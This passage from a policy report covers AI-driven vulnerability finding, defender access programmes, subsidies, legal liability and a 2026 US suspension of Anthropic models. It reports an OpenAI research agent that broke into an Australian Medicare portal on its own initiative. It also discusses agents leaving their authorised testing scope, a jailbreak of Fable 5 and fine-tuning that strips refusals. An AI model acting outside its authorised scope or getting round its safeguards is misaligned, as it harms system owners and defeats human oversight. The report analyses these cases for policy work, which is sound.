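The total appears to count candidates, most of which no person had reviewed, so 217 divided by 37,966 is a poor measure of how quickly maintainers fix what they receive. VulnCheck's September figures allow a better comparison. The ledger then listed 202 findings as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not fixed, so maintainers had fixed about 9%. But Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, which would double the rate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, couldn't reconcile the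 two. By either count, more than four-fifths of the flaws reported to maintainers were still unfixed.

The ledger also leaves out most of Glasswing. KIberblick notes that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Microsoft's July security update is indirect evidence that large companies are fixing a lot of flaws. CyberScoop reported that it covered a record 622, three times the previous record of 206, set in June. It isn't clear how many of those flaws AI found, but the update fixed almost three times as many as Anthropic's open-source ledger shows in total.

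Claude's severity ratings also call for caution. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers only 51.3%. If partners relied on Claude's ratings, the figure of 33,000 serious flaws is probably too high.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because a flaw is unlikely to be exploited if the maintainer fixes it before attackers learn of it.

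Overall, OpenAI's claim holds up for organisations that already run strong models on a large scale. Anthropic reviewed about 6,000 candidate flaws in six months. At that pace, the 23,000 still unreviewed in October would take almost two years to review, and Claude had produced nearly 9,000 more by early November. However, Anthropic's bottleneck is checking flaws, which comes before patching.

Fixing seems to go faster when code owners run the scans themselves. By June, OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 codebases. Its users had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had classified more than 500,000 others as fixed. The second figure is less reliable because a finding can also disappear when a programmer deletes or rewrites the code for another reason. But these owners had chosen to look for flaws and could change the code themselves, while an unpaid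 maintainer receives reports from strangers.

Finding flaws can still be the bottleneck for a team with a weaker model or a poor harness. When Semgrep gave five models whole files to search, they usually missed the known flaw.

### What maintainers receive

Open-source maintainers receive reports generated by other people's AI whether or not they use any themselves. Anthropic, citing comments by maintainers, argues that reports from language models have gone from "mostly slop" to high quality. Garrity describes a less flattering case, in which Mythos reported five flaws in curl, the data-transfer tool. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

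Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, which opened in October, sends reports without human review. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some projects had asked for everything the model found, including unreviewed findings. Each report includes a proof of concept, an explanation and possible patches. Projects get their reports sooner but have to do the triage themselves.

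Of the 34 curl reports made public by November, the maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine. So about three-quarters of the reports they had assessed were not security flaws. VulnCheck believes this casts doubt on Anthropic's 94.2% true positive rate, but that rate covers only findings that a research firm has reviewed, and the curl reports skipped this step. The difference between the two rates may therefore show how much work the reviewers had been doing for maintainers. Curl is also an unusually hard target, because many people have already searched its code for flaws.

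Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* states that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects that can't keep up are better off with the slower, reviewed reports. Delay is also risky, since somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

OpenAI has tried paying for the missing labour. In Patch the Planet, which it founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, researchers first ask maintainers what they want help with. The researchers then check the flaws, remove duplicates and test patches before sending anything. Curl takes part in this programme too, along with Python and Go. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, its page on the wider programme, gives these totals:

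| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects under review | 65 |
| Issues identified | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 661 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 458 |

Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches. The number of accepted patches was about 24% of the number of issues, though one patch can fix several issues, and some issues may be false alarms or still awaiting work. These results look much better than those in Anthropic's ledger, but the researchers worked with 65 projects that had agreed to take part, while Anthropic sent reports to maintainers across open-source software.

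AI can write both reports and patches, but someone skilled still needs to read them. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems.

### Three types of defender

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* rates defenders on the two measures from its 2025 proposal, secure use of AI and importance to others, and distinguishes three types. Some are well-resourced organisations that many others depend on, such as large software companies and cloud providers. Others are critical bodies with weak security, such as hospitals and water utilities. The rest are less critical but can spread the benefits, as an independent researcher might by building a free tool for detecting attacks.

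A large software company mainly needs access to the model, because it already has programmers and a process for releasing updates. Cheap access and a quick application would help a researcher most. A water utility needs people with the skills to use the model, as well as the model itself.

Ee and Kraprayoon offer two ways to decide whom to help first. One is to consider reach, which was IAPS's earlier reason for favouring security firms and software suppliers. The other is to start with services whose failure would do the most damage, such as power, water and communications. They also suggest considering recovery time, since a well-protected power grid might be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

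Choosing by reach protects more organisations for each engineer, but it can miss those that buy no security services at all.

### A water utility on each route

Suppose a town's water utility has two IT staff and no security specialist. It buys the software that controls its pumps and owns the code for its billing website, which a contractor wrote.

With an ordinary account, the staff could ask a general model to explain a supplier's security notice, review their firewall settings or look for mistakes in the billing code. The model might refuse to prove that any of those mistakes could be exploited.

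An AI developer's scanner would be easier to use. Anthropic's Claude Security runs Mythos 5 on code that the customer owns, then lists suspected flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every fix. Neither staff member wrote the website, so the utility would probably have to pay the contractor to check the fixes. The scanner couldn't help with the pump software, because the utility doesn't have the source code.

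Vetted access would let the staff investigate a suspicious file or check whether a published flaw affects their systems, but it wouldn't give them a red team. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the CyScenarioBench benchmark, the safeguards at Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 tasks. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. But that tier requires evidence of offensive skill that the utility doesn't have. An attack test on live pumps could also interrupt the water supply. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that US national laboratories provide digital twins, which are realistic software copies of control systems, so that defenders could test tools safely.

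Building a harness makes little sense for a single website. The utility would need a programmer to write it, test it and notice when it stopped working, and self-hosting the model would add a hosting bill and more engineering.

With a managed service, an outside firm would operate the model and do most of the triage. The utility would still have to list its systems, authorise the work, name someone the firm can call at night, and install the fixes.

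Even installing a fix can be difficult. Utilities and hospitals need their systems running all day, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that patching every flaw would be disruptive and often unnecessary. A utility might, for instance, block outside connections to a flawed pump controller until the next planned shutdown. It would first need to know which other machines have to reach the controller, and the person most likely to know is one of the two people on staff.

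### Subsidies

OpenAI announced the largest offer on 3 September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It committed $1 billion in subsidised access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to essential services such as water and electricity, along with state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The programme started in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries.

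Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. In its announcement, OpenAI also promises training and technical support but doesn't give their share of the total. Credit doesn't pay for people's time, so the team in the previous section's invented budget would still have to find $33,000 of the monthly $39,000. The six-month target is also a problem, because a utility may need that long to approve a new tool and train someone to use it.

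A week later, OpenAI offered Daybreak Blue at half the usual price to every verified US government entity, including state, local and tribal governments. Red is available on request at full price. GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, says the agreement has no minimum order and includes training. A town-owned utility would presumably qualify.

Anthropic's main subsidy is for open-source software. Its $35 million Defender Advantage Fund gives Claude credits to organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and repair in ways others can copy, or try designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants. A water utility would benefit only indirectly, through safer software. During Glasswing, Anthropic had also given open-source security organisations $4 million in direct cash donations, which, unlike Claude credits,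 can pay maintainers' wages.

### Shared services

A small organisation can also get help from a body that serves its whole sector. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) provides threat warnings and incident support to thousands of US public organisations, including utilities, hospitals and schools. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC to train state and local defenders. An initial group gets access to Daybreak and hands-on help with checking flaws, ranking them and organising repairs. If several utilities use the same pump controller, a shared team needs to study a flaw in it only once.

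In its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, Anthropic works with security firms such as CrowdStrike and with specialists in industrial systems such as Dragos and Rockwell Automation. Johnson reports that Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works. The company has also offered models and technical support to more than half of US states.

Governments run their own services. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scans organisations' internet-facing systems for known flaws through its Cyber Hygiene programme. IAPS recommends the programme as a model for AI-based services. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want federal agencies to try autonomous penetration testing on their own networks first. If it works, CISA could offer it to local governments and infrastructure operators.

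CISA may lack the staff for this. In April, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had slashed the agency's funding and staffing and proposed further cuts. The administration's nominee to lead CISA had been waiting more than a year for Senate approval.

A smaller public project focuses on hospitals. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, which brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff to build tools that find and patch flaws. One team is building digital twins of whole hospitals for testing.

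### Turning access into protection

IAPS researchers Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt have criticised Glasswing and OpenAI's programme for concentrating on who gets a model. They argue that defenders also have to connect the model to their systems and daily work, which takes expertise, money and room to experiment. They add that finding vulnerabilities faster can help attackers if the organisations using the software can't keep up with the fixes.

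Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will solve this soon. Small utilities and hospitals are a fragmented group of customers, so security companies have little reason to design products for them. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for engineers to work inside these organisations, and to promise to buy tools that meet a set standard. They also suggest a national service programme to train people to help organisations with few resources.

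Developers reply that getting started no longer takes long. When Anthropic launched Claude Security, it said the product required no custom agent or API integration, and told organisations already using Claude that "you can start scanning today" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*). Even with a few days' wait for Defense Access, a team that owns its code and has programmers could plausibly have its first findings within a week.

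The water utility could scan its billing website just as quickly, but it would then have a list of suspected flaws and nobody to assess them. The developers largely accept this. OpenAI wrote in September that access is useful only if defenders have the training and support to use it. In October Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

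There is little public evidence on whether the newer programmes help weaker organisations. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credit, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It says that teams found and patched flaws without interrupting the water supply, but doesn't say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed. OpenAI also held a meeting for utilities that together serve more than half of the US population, but attendance doesn't show that their security improved. Its most detailed repair results come from Patch the Planet, where it paid experts to do the checking and much of the patching.

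## Who answers for misuse

After misuse, prosecutors can charge someone with a crime, the victim can sue for its losses, and the companies involved can enforce their contracts with each other. A different party may be held responsible in each case. For example, a bank that committed no crime could still lose its vetted access because one employee broke the programme's rules.

### What the contracts assign

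Daybreak members must agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which bans using the company's services to compromise an information system. Exceeding authorisation counts as compromise even without malicious intent, so an honest tester whose agent enters the wrong server may break the policy. Daybreak approval isn't permission to test any particular system, so a tester can't cite it as a defence if a server's owner objects.

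Anthropic applies its Usage Policy in full at every tier. A security firm that wants to serve customers must also accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the service. Anthropic's help page doesn't describe how the addendum divides liability, and signing off doesn't necessarily make the officer personally liable. Before making promises to a client, the firm should check who pays if the model attacks the wrong system. It should also download its application and the terms it accepted, which Anthropic offers as a PDF.

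Developers' general terms usually include indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. In Anthropic's standard commercial terms from 2025, the company indemnified customers against claims that its service infringed intellectual property, and customers indemnified Anthropic against claims arising from use that broke its policies. OpenAI's business terms from that year divided the risk similarly. Both companies generally capped liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate different terms, and a programme's own terms may override the standard ones.

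Suppose a bank pays a developer $72,000 a year, and the developer's mistake exposes stored prompts that describe flaws in the bank's systems. If the bank loses $2 million, a cap of one year's fees would limit its claim to $72,000. The cap doesn't bind outsiders, so if the bank's tester used the developer's model to attack another company, that company could sue the developer for its full loss, provided the law gave it a claim. The developer could then ask the bank to pay under the indemnity.

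### Unauthorised access in US and UK law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Act doesn't define "without authorisation", but it defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information the person isn't entitled to obtain or alter.

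In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database had not exceeded authorised access. The officer's job included access to that database, whatever the reason for the search. The test is whether a part of the computer is open or closed to the user.

The court left open whether only technical barriers can close off part of a computer, or whether written rules can too. A penetration tester's scope is often set only in writing. If a contract covers a web server but excludes the database behind it, and no password separates them, it isn't clear under US law whether entering the database is a crime.

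Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence if they make a computer perform a function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from someone who does. A tester who honestly believes that a client owns a server therefore lacks the required knowledge, even if the client lied.

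### An approved user attacks an outsider

If a bank's penetration tester uses Red Team Access to break into a former employer's network, the tester has committed a crime in either country, and Anthropic can withdraw the bank's access. It is less certain that the victim could make the bank pay damages.

In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket wasn't liable for an auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing the employer's business. The bank could argue the same, unless it had been careless itself, for instance by ignoring warnings about the tester. A security firm would have a weaker defence if its employee attacked a client's competitor to win the firm more work. Under US federal law, the firm could also be guilty of the crime if the employee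 acted within the scope of the job and partly for the firm's benefit.

The victim might also sue the developer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, but it rules out claims for negligent design of software. The victim would have to sue under other law, such as negligence, or argue that the developer had helped the attacker. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting a group use their ordinary services, because aiding requires conscious and culpable participation.

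Selling a general model to a stranger probably falls well short of that. In a vetted programme, however, the developer has loosened safeguards for a particular user and still monitors the account. Careful vetting would help the developer show that it took reasonable care, while an ignored warning about the account would help the victim. Apparently no court has decided how much either should count. If the tester had used a self-hosted open-weight model, no developer would have approved them, and the victim could pursue few parties other than the tester and the employer.

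### A thief uses an approved account

A thief who takes over an approved account and uses it to attack someone commits one offence against the account holder and another against the target. The account holder had no part in the attack and so lacks the intent required for either crime.

Contracts can be harsher. OpenAI's standard terms of use, for example, have made account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts. An organisation in Anthropic's programme has attested that it uses security controls such as multi-factor authentication. If a thief got in because the organisation hadn't turned on multi-factor authentication, it would have broken its promise to Anthropic, and a victim of the misuse could cite the false attestation as evidence of carelessness. The victim would still have to show that the organisation owed it a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to make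 one party pay for a stranger's crime.

A thief can also get in through the developer rather than a customer. In the reported case of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, the group used a contractor's access, so no customer had failed to protect a login.

If someone steals a login to an in-house harness that runs on a rented model, the team still answers to the model's developer for the account behind it. If the model is self-hosted, no developer has a contract to enforce or an account to suspend, so the organisation has to stop the thief itself. Its duties then come from the general law and its promises to clients.

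### An agent leaves its authorised scope

Suppose a security firm tells an agent to test a client's two servers, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's server. Nobody at the firm chose that target. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that such cases are hard to prosecute because an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't have intent or knowledge in the legal sense. A prosecutor has to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it.

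Criminal responsibility is easy to assign when somebody uses an agent as a tool to attack a chosen victim, but much harder when the operator neither directed nor foresaw the attack. Laws against reckless damage don't help much. The US offence requires intentional unauthorised access before the reckless damage, and the UK offence requires the person to know that the act was unauthorised. A firm that carelessly gave an agent too much freedom might therefore have committed neither offence. If its staff noticed the break-in and let the agent continue, a prosecutor could argue that from then on they knew the access was unauthorised.

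In a negligence claim, the supplier would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, was careless and caused a loss, but it wouldn't have to prove intent. Published test results could help, because after OpenAI's scope test, a firm that gave GPT-5.6-Cyber an open network connection would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. The claim could still fail if the supplier had lost only staff time and money, because US and UK courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

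The firm's contract with its client may be stricter, for example if the firm promised to stay within scope regardless of fault. With a managed service, the client would seek compensation from the firm, unless the client had supplied the wrong addresses. An organisation that built its own harness chose the agent's permissions and network connections, so it would have a weaker case for blaming the model's developer than a customer using the developer's own tool would.

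### The Medicare breach

In 2026 the Australian government had to decide how to respond to an AI agent that had broken into a system without being told to. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was for internal use, to research medical spending and had not given it the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

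The agent found it could send commands to the server through the public interface without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
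| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

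The government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened and about a month after OpenAI documented it. Albanese's office and the national cyber officials learned of it nine days later, because Services Australia at first treated the email as an ordinary flaw report.

#### Legal consequences

Albanese said the government's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported. Hattie pointed to the offence of unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, but couldn't say whether anyone had committed it. Under Australian law, a prosecutor can attribute intent to a company by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but would still have to persuade a court that the agent's break-in counted as the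 company's own act.

Apparently, no court will hear that argument in this case. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The decision not to prosecute isn't a ruling that OpenAI acted lawfully. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company apologised and set up an Australian task force.

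The prime minister's department, PM&C, led the inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a set time, and explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Both proposals address the reason companies have to stay quiet when they expect their reports to be used as evidence against them.

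The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties on frontier AI companies. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers whose models engage in harmful conduct. A prosecutor would have to show that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but not that anyone intended it.

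Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. In those cases a person makes the payment, and the court can check whether it was bribery. An AI agent can't commit a crime, so the new law would have to define "harmful conduct" separately. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, the recommendation also covers only companies responsible for developing a model. A security firm running someone else's model might fall outside it, and a team that had fine-tuned an open-weight model could be a borderline case.

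#### How far the case applies to defenders

The breach involved no defender, customer or vetted account, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic or OpenAI would handle an attack by an approved user, or of how a firm and its client would divide the loss. The agent was also doing ordinary research, whereas a penetration tester deliberately runs an agent that breaks into computers. A prosecutor could therefore more easily prove that the tester intended to gain access, and the dispute would mostly be about whether the tester knew that the access was unauthorised.

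The case is more informative about evidence, because Services Australia learned of the break-in from the company responsible. If a small firm's self-hosted agent had broken in instead, Services Australia might never have found out unless the firm came forward.

### A self-hosted model or tool leaks

Suppose thieves copy a security firm's list of unpatched flaws in ten clients' products and exploit one of them. The thieves have committed the crime, but the firm faces claims from clients whose secrets it had promised to protect. Because the firm hosted everything itself, no AI developer shares the blame. If the leak included personal data, UK law would normally require the organisation responsible for that data to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach.

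The UK also makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. A careless leak doesn't meet that test, but a researcher who deliberately publishes a working exploit could commit the offence if they believe criminals will probably use it.

In a vetted programme, the model's weights stay with the developer, but the customer's findings can leak from either company. Each would then have to show that the leak didn't come from its own systems.

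### Who holds the evidence

The victim's own logs may show what happened to its machines, but usually not who directed the model or what that person asked for.

| Case | Evidence in a vetted programme | Evidence with a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved user attacks an outsider | The developer's stored prompts and the employer's records | The employer's logs, which the attacker may have been able to change |
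| Thief uses the account | The developer's and the employer's sign-in records | The organisation's sign-in records |
| Agent leaves its scope | Prompts held by the developer, commands logged by the harness, and the written scope | The harness's logs and the written scope |
| Tool or findings leak | Access records at both companies | The organisation's access records |

A court can order a company to hand over its records, but only if they still exist. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own data. A developer that kept a customer's prompts for only 30 days would have deleted them by then, unless it had saved them for an investigation. The customer could then need its own logs to prove that an agent had acted against instructions, so it has a legal reason to keep them even when no developer requires it.

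### Duties on modified models and licence terms

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. According to guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original:

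> computing power for the modification > ⅓ × computing power for the original training

If the team can't find out how much compute the original model's training took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A team that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to meet the duties only for its modification. The guidelines aren't binding on courts.

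Very few defenders would reach the threshold. For example, a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold would then be about 9.6 × 10²³ operations. Further training on 5 billion tokens of security text would use about 9.6 × 10²⁰, a thousandth of the threshold.

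The threshold measures computing power, not the effect of a change, so a team could remove most of a model's refusals with a little training and stay far below it. The Act also focuses on models that companies place on the EU market. Its recitals generally exclude a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A security firm that used a heavily modified model to serve clients would therefore be more likely to have obligations under the Act than a bank that used one to check its own code.

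Open-weight licences mostly leave the risk with the user. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability as far as the law allows. A security firm that offers its clients a warranty on such a model does so on its own behalf and must indemnify the original authors against any resulting claims. Meta's stricter licence for Llama 3.1 lists forbidden uses and requires licensees to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use. Like a developer's terms of service, these clauses don't bind an outsider whom the model harms.

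### Liability for developers, users or insurers

Developers are best placed to make a model safer, and PM&C's review notes that they know the most about its behaviour. Customers can't inspect the training or run billions of tests. If developers had to pay for the harm their models caused, they would have a stronger reason to fix problems before release. In a 2024 article, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued that AI developers should be strictly liable for some harms, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people in charge to face criminal liability, because fines are too small to matter to such wealthy companies.

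The EU is making some claims against developers easier. Its revised product liability rules treat software as a product and let people claim compensation for certain harm caused by defects without proving fault. They cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital couldn't recover the cost of an outage, but an injured patient might. The rules exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer.

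The main objection to strict liability is its effect on access. A developer that had to pay for every attack by an approved user would probably reject more applicants, starting with small organisations that couldn't repay it. The developer would also have little control over a model whose weights it had already published.

Supporters of user liability point out that the user picks the target, knows whether the owner agreed and can disconnect the agent. Walsh made a similar point about OpenAI, which was running its own agent and could have disconnected the computer from the internet. Making users responsible gives them a reason to limit the agent's network access. However, a user may be unable to predict an unusual model failure, and a four-person testing firm may not have the money to compensate anyone.

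It makes more sense to divide liability according to what each party controls. A user can reasonably answer for getting permission, choosing targets and securing the account, and a developer for flaws in the model or its tools that a careful customer couldn't have found. Much of this could go into contracts now, but only courts or legislators can decide what someone outside the contract may claim.

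Insurance could make sure that victims get paid, and insurers would then have a reason to set standards. In the 1890s, US fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. Cyber insurers could similarly charge less to firms that run their agents on restricted networks, and send auditors to check.

Suppose a firm runs 10,000 agent tasks a year, and one in a hundred scope violations leads to a $500,000 claim. In OpenAI's test without safety instructions, the violation rate was 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber and 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At those rates, the firm would have about seven violations a year with GPT-6 Cyber and expected claims of $35,000. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, it would have 551 violations and expected claims of about $2.8 million. An insurer with reliable figures like these would charge far more to cover the older model, or refuse to cover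 it.

Insurers don't yet have such figures for real work, and a model's behaviour can change with each release. They also prefer risks that don't all go wrong together, and one fault in a popular model could cause claims from hundreds of customers in the same week. Some insurers are limiting their exposure. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Policies also commonly exclude an insured person's deliberate crimes, so a firm should check whether its own policy covers an employee's attack, a thief's use of its account and an agent that acts outside its instructions.

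## What happens when access is withdrawn

A defender can lose access to a frontier model without breaking any rules. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That night Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including US security teams it had vetted. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5 until September.

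### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday, at 5:21 pm Washington time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic employees.

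Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Vetting didn't solve this, because approving a company doesn't reveal each employee's citizenship. Anthropic's other models kept working.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list of approved organisations had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

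On 30 June another letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, while customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got only a promise of access "as quickly as possible". Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 at that point, despite the end of the legal restriction. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners.

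#### The government's reasons

The government has given only a partial explanation. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. An administration official gave a more immediate reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026): another company said it had jailbroken Mythos, that is, got past its safeguards. The company was Amazon, and Anthropic says the model was Fable 5. According to Semafor, officials also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

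Concern about particular partners better explains why vetted users lost Mythos 5, and it fits Lutnick's later list of approved organisations. A jailbreak of the public model doesn't explain the loss, because Anthropic had already lifted some of Mythos 5's safeguards for those users.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments hadn't reviewed the order, because this kind of letter doesn't require the process that a licence application does.

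#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and says the model identified a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled models over findings like this, developers could hardly release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

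Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one exploit. So the examples gave attackers little they couldn't already get. The tests don't show what else the bypass might have let people do, and Amazon hasn't published its report.

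To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so Fable 5 was more restrictive than before when defenders with ordinary accounts regained access.

#### Whether using a model is an export

US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reason to doubt that using a hosted model counts as a release, because the user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could still argue that foreign labs can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers.

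A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Doubts about the order's legality did not help defenders in the meantime, because Anthropic had obeyed it within hours.

### What defenders lost

The order didn't name the older Mythos Preview, and some Glasswing partners kept access to it. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic didn't explain how it decided who could keep access. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had been using the newest version of Mythos and was among those affected.

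ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learned that it would no longer get the access Anthropic had offered. It had probably not used the model yet, since the two were still negotiating terms. However, Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* describes ENISA as losing access, and the Financial Times had reported on 2 June that it was already in the programme.

More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The signatories warned that taking the best capabilities from defenders "without a good reason" was dangerous while adversaries were advancing (Fortune, 2026). Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code".

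These arguments about the policy don't include a count of delayed patches or interrupted investigations. The damage probably varied a lot. A maintainer with a long queue of unfixed flaws could go two weeks without finding new ones, while a team responding to a break-in might have needed the model that night.

### Other ways a managed route can end or change

A government order is the most abrupt way to lose access, but most changes are more ordinary.

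| Change | Example | What the defender can usually still use |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Models that the order doesn't name |
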